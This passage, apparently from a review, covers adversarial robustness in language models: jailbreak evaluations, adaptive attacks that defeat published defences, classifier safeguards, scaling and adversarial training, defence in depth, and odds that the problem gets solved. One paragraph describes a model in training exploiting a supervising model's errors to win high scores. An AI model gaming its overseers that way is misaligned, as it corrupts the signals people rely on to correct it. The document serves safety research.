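Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. An attacker can also write anything, so there is no natural counterpart to the limit of 8 on changes to each colour value.

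Without a precise objective or a limit, developers can't write down the min-max problem that adversarial training is meant to solve. Text also consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually by following a gradient. People still found better attacks than automatic methods did, so a defence that passed an automatic test might fail against a patient person. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model makes mistakes too. Companies change their systems without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

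*Position* argues from case studies and doesn't measure how well defences work, but later experiments supported it. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 recently published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The new attacks got past all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Several of the same researchers had similar results in 2018 and 2020.

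Companies' own safeguards have held up better, though not perfectly. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a system that uses separate models to screen what users ask and what the main model answers. In automated tests, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

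The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but that some had become much harder to find. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse requests in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but distinguish progress against typical attacks from progress in the worst case. Increasing the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours will stop most casual users but not a well-funded group, and a successful method can spread to people who could not have found it themselves. Whether this progress is enough depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do.

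### Whether larger models are more robust

*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) tested language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, which avoided disputes over what counts as harmful. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak and differed between tasks. On spam, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the smallest models and 10% against the largest. On some other tasks, size made little difference.

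Adversarial training used computation much more efficiently. Each time the researchers doubled the computation they used for it, an attacker needed about twice as much to succeed equally often. But the defender still needed orders of magnitude more than the attacker. As a hypothetical example, a developer who spends $1 million on training might force an attacker to spend $1,000, and spending $2 million would raise that to $2,000. A large company might accept this because it pays only once while every attacker has to pay separately, but that advantage is lost if attackers share what they find.

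The protection also carried over well to attacks that were merely more persistent than those in training. When the attack took a slightly different form, the small models lost most of the benefit, while the larger ones kept more. Size may therefore help mainly by making adversarial training generalise better. Gleave noted that his models were small by the standards of the time, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

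A large public competition in 2025 supported the same conclusion. Andy Zou and colleagues collected 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. More capable agents were not reliably more robust. The improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is also consistent with this, since the company credited new training techniques rather than the model's size.

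### Managing the risk without robust models

A system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris reviewed the evidence of real attacks and found little. They concluded that for many organisations, either an attack is too unlikely to justify the cost and lost accuracy of a robust model, or a cheaper protection exists outside the model. They also described cases in which an organisation does need a robust model.

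Defence in depth is the security practice of using several protections together. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observes that ordinary software also has bugs that are hard to reproduce and code too large for anyone to understand fully, yet engineers manage to protect it. A difficulty more specific to machine learning is that models make mistakes all the time, so a defender who sees an odd error can't easily tell whether it is an attack or an unfamiliar input.

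If a system has three layers of protection that each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. An attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but the chance falls to 2% if the company running the system closes the account after 20 suspicious attempts. Eykholt and colleagues emphasise this kind of account monitoring because most attacks need many trial queries that look nothing like normal use.

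The weak point of defence in depth is the assumption that layers fail independently. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences, including some designed to work together, and found that the combinations were hardly stronger than their parts. An attacker who knows all the layers can look for one input that gets past them all. Defence in depth works better when the layers are of different kinds. An input that fools two image filters does not help an attacker get around a query limit or a person who has to approve a large payment.

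Rando and colleagues add that layered systems are hard for outsiders to test, especially when companies keep the details secret. A company's only reason for believing its system is secure may then be that nobody competent has examined it.

Defence in depth is less reassuring if the attacker is an AI system in training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that many plans for making advanced AI safe use one model to supervise another. For example, a model that has learned people's preferences may score another model's answers. Training then rewards the model being scored for getting high scores, including any it gets by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. That model makes a huge number of attempts and can't be banned like a human user. FAR.AI therefore favoured research on alignment methods that still work when the supervising models have such flaws, and considered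 this much more neglected than robustness itself. Carlini similarly urged safety researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first.

### Slow progress and the odds of a solution

In his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed measuring the field's progress by how much researchers learn rather than how much robustness they gain. By this standard, some broken defences were useful because each exposed a new way for an evaluation to go wrong. He still thought researchers had learned less than he had hoped, and a year later he found them repeating known mistakes.

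Models have improved on the narrower measure. Under the standard attack on CIFAR-10, the best models' error rate has fallen from 56% to 26% since 2017, and they have also become more accurate on ordinary photographs. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work on language models concentrate on similarly well-defined problems, because researchers can measure their progress on them. They think researchers who can't solve the precise version of a problem have little hope of solving the vague one, and they reject the more optimistic interpretation that the field looks stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones.

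In 2023, FAR.AI judged that adversarial robustness had received much attention but seen modest progress. It then estimated when researchers would solve the problem. Its estimates refer to transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Outcome | FAR.AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% |
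| Never solved | 35% |

By FAR.AI's lenient standard, the problem would be solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could still trick them in ways that caused smaller losses. A model could meet that standard with accuracy well short of perfect on RobustBench. The estimates are subjective and depend partly on when transformative AI arrives. FAR.AI thought a solution within ten years was unlikely, given how little the previous ten had achieved. Anyone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore put the first figure lower.

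In his 2024 talk, Gleave sounded more hopeful about the available methods, though he gave no new odds. He called the problem "pretty tractable" and urged the leading companies to use adversarial training on a larger scale than a nonprofit could afford. But he still thought attackers had a large advantage, and said adversarial training would have to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be a viable defence.
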